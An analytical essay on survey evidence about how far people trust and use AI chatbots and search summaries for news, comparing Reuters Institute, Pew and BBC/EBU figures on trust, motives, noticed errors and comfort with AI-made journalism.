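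Much of the disagreement disappears when chatbots and search summaries are considered separately. Most people who use standalone chatbots for news also use several other sources, and nothing in the polls shows that chatbots are the main way people get news. The infrastructure argument fits search summaries better, because they reach a majority of people without being sought out, though less often for breaking news than for background. How much that matters depends on what people would have read without the summaries, which surveys cannot establish. An experiment could test this by hiding summaries from a random half of searchers and comparing which sites the two groups visited.

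## How far people trust chatbots compared with search engines and news outlets

Fewer people trust news from chatbots than trust the news in general. The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report found that 20% of respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. In the UK, only 6% trusted news from chatbots.

Not all of the other 80% distrust chatbots. Simon reports, from the Reuters Institute's later survey on generative AI, that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy. In the institute's 2025 six-country survey, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini and 12% trusted Microsoft's Copilot. Most other brands scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in most of the six countries, but not in the UK.

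### Users and non-users

The 20% is an average across chatbot users, 44% of whom trust news from chatbots, and non-users, 17% of whom do. If *u* is the share of users, then 44*u* + 17(1 − *u*) = 20, so users make up about 11% of the total. Because all three percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 15%.

The share of people counted as users fits the 10% who use chatbots for news each week, but it is far too low to include everyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose. The "non-users" must therefore include many people who use ChatGPT for work or recipes but not for news. The Reuters Institute concludes that low trust comes largely from people who aren't using the technology. More precisely, it comes largely from people who don't use chatbots for news, some of whom may know chatbots well.

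Wider use of chatbots for news would raise overall trust only slowly if trust stayed at 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. If 30% of people used chatbots for news, overall trust would be about 25% (0.30 × 44 + 0.70 × 17). About three-quarters of the public would have to use them for news before overall trust reached the 37% who trust most news.

The assumption that each group's trust stays the same could easily be wrong. If the new users already trusted chatbots, overall trust would still be 20% because nobody had changed their mind. Trust among the remaining non-users would fall to about 10% because the more trusting people had left that group. Overall trust would rise to 25% only if using chatbots for news made people trust them more. Bad experiences could instead lower trust.

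Most of the gap between Britain and the average is a difference among people who don't get news from chatbots, so low use doesn't explain the British result. About 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for news. Even if none of them trusted chatbot news, no more than 7% of British non-users could trust it, compared with 17% of non-users across all markets.

### Why users' trust is 44% in one survey and 72% in another

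The 2026 Generative AI and News survey produced much higher figures. According to Simon, 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers. The main results come from a different group of people, who rated something different.

| Group | What they rated | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, Digital News Report 2026 | News from AI chatbots | 20% |
| Those who don't use chatbots for news | News from AI chatbots | 17% |
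| Those who use chatbots for news | News from AI chatbots | 44% |
| Those who used AI for news, nine countries, 2026 | The answers | 72% |
| Those who used AI for factual questions, nine countries, 2026 | The answers | 75% |
| Those who used AI for advice, nine countries, 2026 | The answers | 76% |
| All respondents, six countries, 2025 | ChatGPT | 29% |
| Those who saw AI search summaries, six countries, 2025 | The summaries | 50% |

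Much of the difference between 20% and 72% comes from who was asked. About 9% of people use AI for news in a given week, so 72% of them is only 6% or 7% of the public. Polling only users leaves out the people who avoid AI for news because they distrust it.

But the 44% also describes users, so the most likely explanation for the gap between 44% and 72% is the wording of the questions. The Digital News Report asks about news from chatbots in general, so answers can reflect products respondents have never tried and stories about chatbots inventing facts. The later survey asks people about the answers they got themselves. Someone can be satisfied with ChatGPT's account of a transfer deal and still think chatbots are a poor source of news.

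The mix of countries probably doesn't explain the 28-point gap between the two surveys. Trust in chatbots tends to be lower where fewer people use them for news, and the later survey's nine countries include several of those, so it should have found less trust. It took place about half a year after the first, but a 28-point rise in that time would be extraordinary.

### Search engines and news outlets

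None of the three polling programmes has published a question asking people to rate their trust in chatbots, search engines and news outlets together. Anyone ranking these sources has to combine answers to questions about other things.

The nearest figures for search cover AI summaries rather than search engines as a whole. In 2025 the Reuters Institute found that 54% of people in six countries had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, and that 50% of those who had seen such answers trusted them. Many of the rest were neutral. The 50% is close to the 44% for chatbots, but it comes from a less self-selected group, since many of them saw the answers without choosing to use AI.

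Their trust also had limits. Many said they check the answers against other sources, especially on health and politics. Respondents said they trusted the summaries because they are fast and convenient and because AI draws on a vast amount of information. Speed is not evidence of accuracy, so some people seem to use "trust" to mean that an answer is useful enough to rely on for everyday purposes.

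The 2025 Digital News Report asked people where they would go to check something in the news that they suspected was false, which is a question about behaviour rather than trust. They could choose several answers. The most common was a news source they trust, at 38%, while about a third chose a search engine and 9% chose an AI chatbot. The wording favours news outlets, because it limits that option to sources the respondent already trusts but covers search engines and chatbots in general. People who choose a search engine may also be using it to reach a newspaper or a government website.

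People can trust news outlets more than chatbots and still expect AI to make the outlets worse. The 2025 six-country survey asked whether the use of generative AI by various sectors would make people's experience of them better or worse. Optimists outnumbered pessimists for search engines, but pessimists outnumbered optimists for news media. Nielsen's *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI* reports a similar pattern from the 2026 survey, which asked about the effect on society. More people were optimistic than pessimistic about AI companies' own use of the technology, while the reverse was true for its use by news media.

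Trust in chatbots may also depend on trust in the outlets they cite. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. More than 90% trusted the AI answer when they completely trusted the cited source. The share was about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

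The survey was part of a study for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which has an interest in showing that AI companies need its members' journalism. The difference is still large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that adding a respected name to an answer would raise trust by that much. Some people trust most things and others trust nothing, so trust in a source and trust in an answer would go together even if the citation had no effect. Showing people identical answers with randomly chosen source names would test whether the name itself raises trust.

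### Whether trust or speed drives use

Two Reuters Institute reports from 2026 appear to disagree about how much trust matters. The Digital News Report's chapter on chatbots argues that trust is important in whether people use them for news at all. In the Generative AI and News survey, Simon found that trust is not the main reason people use AI. Of the reasons offered, 64% chose faster and easier answers, 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language, and only 21% chose getting more reliable information than from other sources.

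The evidence linking trust in chatbots to their use for news is correlational. Countries where more people trust chatbots for news tend to have more people using them for it, and the Reuters Institute found this relationship considerably stronger than the one for social media. Individuals who trust chatbots are also several times more likely to use them for news. The figures for users and non-users give a similar result. If 11% of people are users, about 24% of those who trust chatbots use them for news, compared with about 8% of everyone else.

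The institute suggests that the link between trust and use is weaker for social media than for chatbots because people often see news on social media without looking for it. They have to choose to open a chatbot, so distrust may be more likely to put them off.

These correlations are compatible with Simon's findings, because the reports cover different questions. Someone might say they chose a taxi app because it is quick, but they wouldn't use it if they thought the drivers were dangerous. Surveys of users' reasons also can't show what keeps non-users away.

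The reliability option also applies only to people who think AI is *more* reliable than other sources, so someone who considers a chatbot about as reliable as a news site has no reason to choose it. This helps explain why so few users give reliability as a reason even though 72% of those who use AI for news trust the answers.

Answers to the Digital News Report's question about motives also support Simon. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news. Trust is not a strict requirement, since 56% of these users did not say they trusted news from chatbots. Trust seems to make people more likely to use chatbots for news, but it doesn't seem to be what most of them are looking for.

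It is harder to tell whether trust or use comes first. About three-quarters of the people who trust news from chatbots don't use them for news, so trust can exist without use. This is consistent with some people trusting chatbots before they start using them for news, though many may never start.

Using chatbots could also lead people to trust them, if they find the answers good enough. But getting news from chatbots can't explain much of the difference in trust between countries. The share of people who use them for news in Britain is about six points below the average. Since trust is 27 points higher among users than non-users, that would lower British trust by less than two points, but it is actually 14 points below the average. Experience with chatbots for other purposes, press coverage or general attitudes to technology might explain more of the difference.

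Trends over time also don't yet show whether trust in chatbots or use of them comes first. Weekly use for news rose by three points between 2025 and 2026. Even if every new user had become as trusting as existing users, overall trust would have risen by only 0.8 points, too little for the survey to detect. Age is a further complication because younger people use chatbots more and are slightly more trusting, at least of search summaries. Only surveys that follow the same people over time could settle which comes first.

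### What users notice and what tests find

In the Pew Research Center's August 2026 survey, Haner reports, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. A year earlier, Pew found that about half did, including 16% who often or extremely often saw news they thought was inaccurate. Another 22% in the earlier survey said they rarely or never did, and 29% weren't sure.

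The share of Americans who ever get news from chatbots grew from 25% to 35% over the same year. The share of *all* adults who notice inaccurate news from chatbots at least sometimes therefore rose from about 12% to 20%. Chatbots did not necessarily become less accurate, since people who use them more have more chances to see an error, and users may have become better at spotting errors.

Noticing mistakes doesn't necessarily stop people from using chatbots. In 2025, adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to get news from chatbots at least sometimes, even though 59% of users aged 18 to 29 said they saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Noticing mistakes doesn't rule out trust either. If Pew's 57% and Simon's 72% applied to the same people, at least 29% of them would both trust the answers and regularly see errors. The two surveys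 cover different populations, but the overlap is plausible, since people also trust newspapers that print corrections.

Users' impressions are a poor measure of chatbots' accuracy, and tests in which people check the answers against the facts are better evidence. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 24% of those who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, while 33% found it difficult and 42% weren't sure.

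*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the largest test of chatbots' news answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not an error rate, though it is often taken for one. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%.

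The chatbots' answers date from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models that produced them. The broadcasters that assessed the answers compete with chatbots for audiences and do the same kind of work. No equivalent test scored news outlets by the same criteria, so the 20% figure can't show how much less accurate chatbots are than the press.

The 20% figure suggests that users in 2025 missed many errors. If 20% of answers have a major accuracy problem, and the problems are spread evenly, someone has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer after five questions and an 89% chance after ten. A regular user who had rarely or never noticed a mistake had probably missed some.

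### Comfort with news made by AI

Trusting a chatbot's answer is different from wanting news organisations to publish AI-written articles. The Generative AI and News surveys have covered the two separately since 2024. In 2025 the Reuters Institute found that people's comfort with news made using AI depended on how much of the work humans did.

| How the news is made | Comfortable, 2025 |
|---|---|
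| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human | 62% |

The 2026 results barely differ from those of 2025. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 12% for news made entirely by AI and 19% for news made with some human oversight. The second figure is two points lower than in 2025, a difference the institute would not treat as meaningful.

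Weekly use of generative AI in the six original countries rose from 34% to 51%, while average comfort with AI-made news stayed flat. If using AI made people more comfortable with AI-made news, that average should have risen somewhat. Nielsen describes attitudes to AI in news as relatively settled and much more negative than users' views of the tools themselves, and finds users far more optimistic about AI in general than non-users. If users are also more comfortable with AI-made news, the flat average could mean that recent users are less enthusiastic than earlier ones, or that non-users have become more negative.

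The low comfort figure is consistent with the 72% who trust the answers they get about news. Only about 9% of people use AI for news each week, fewer than the 12% who are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Many users probably also see a chatbot's summary as a way of reading journalists' work rather than a replacement for it.

People are much more accepting when AI does routine tasks. In 2025, 55% were comfortable with journalists using it to edit spelling and grammar and 53% with translation, but only 19% with artificial presenters or authors. Comfort may also depend on whether people believe journalists check the results. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, including 57% of people who strongly trust the news and 19% of those who strongly distrust it. People who already distrust an outlet are therefore the least likely to believe its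 promise to keep humans in charge.
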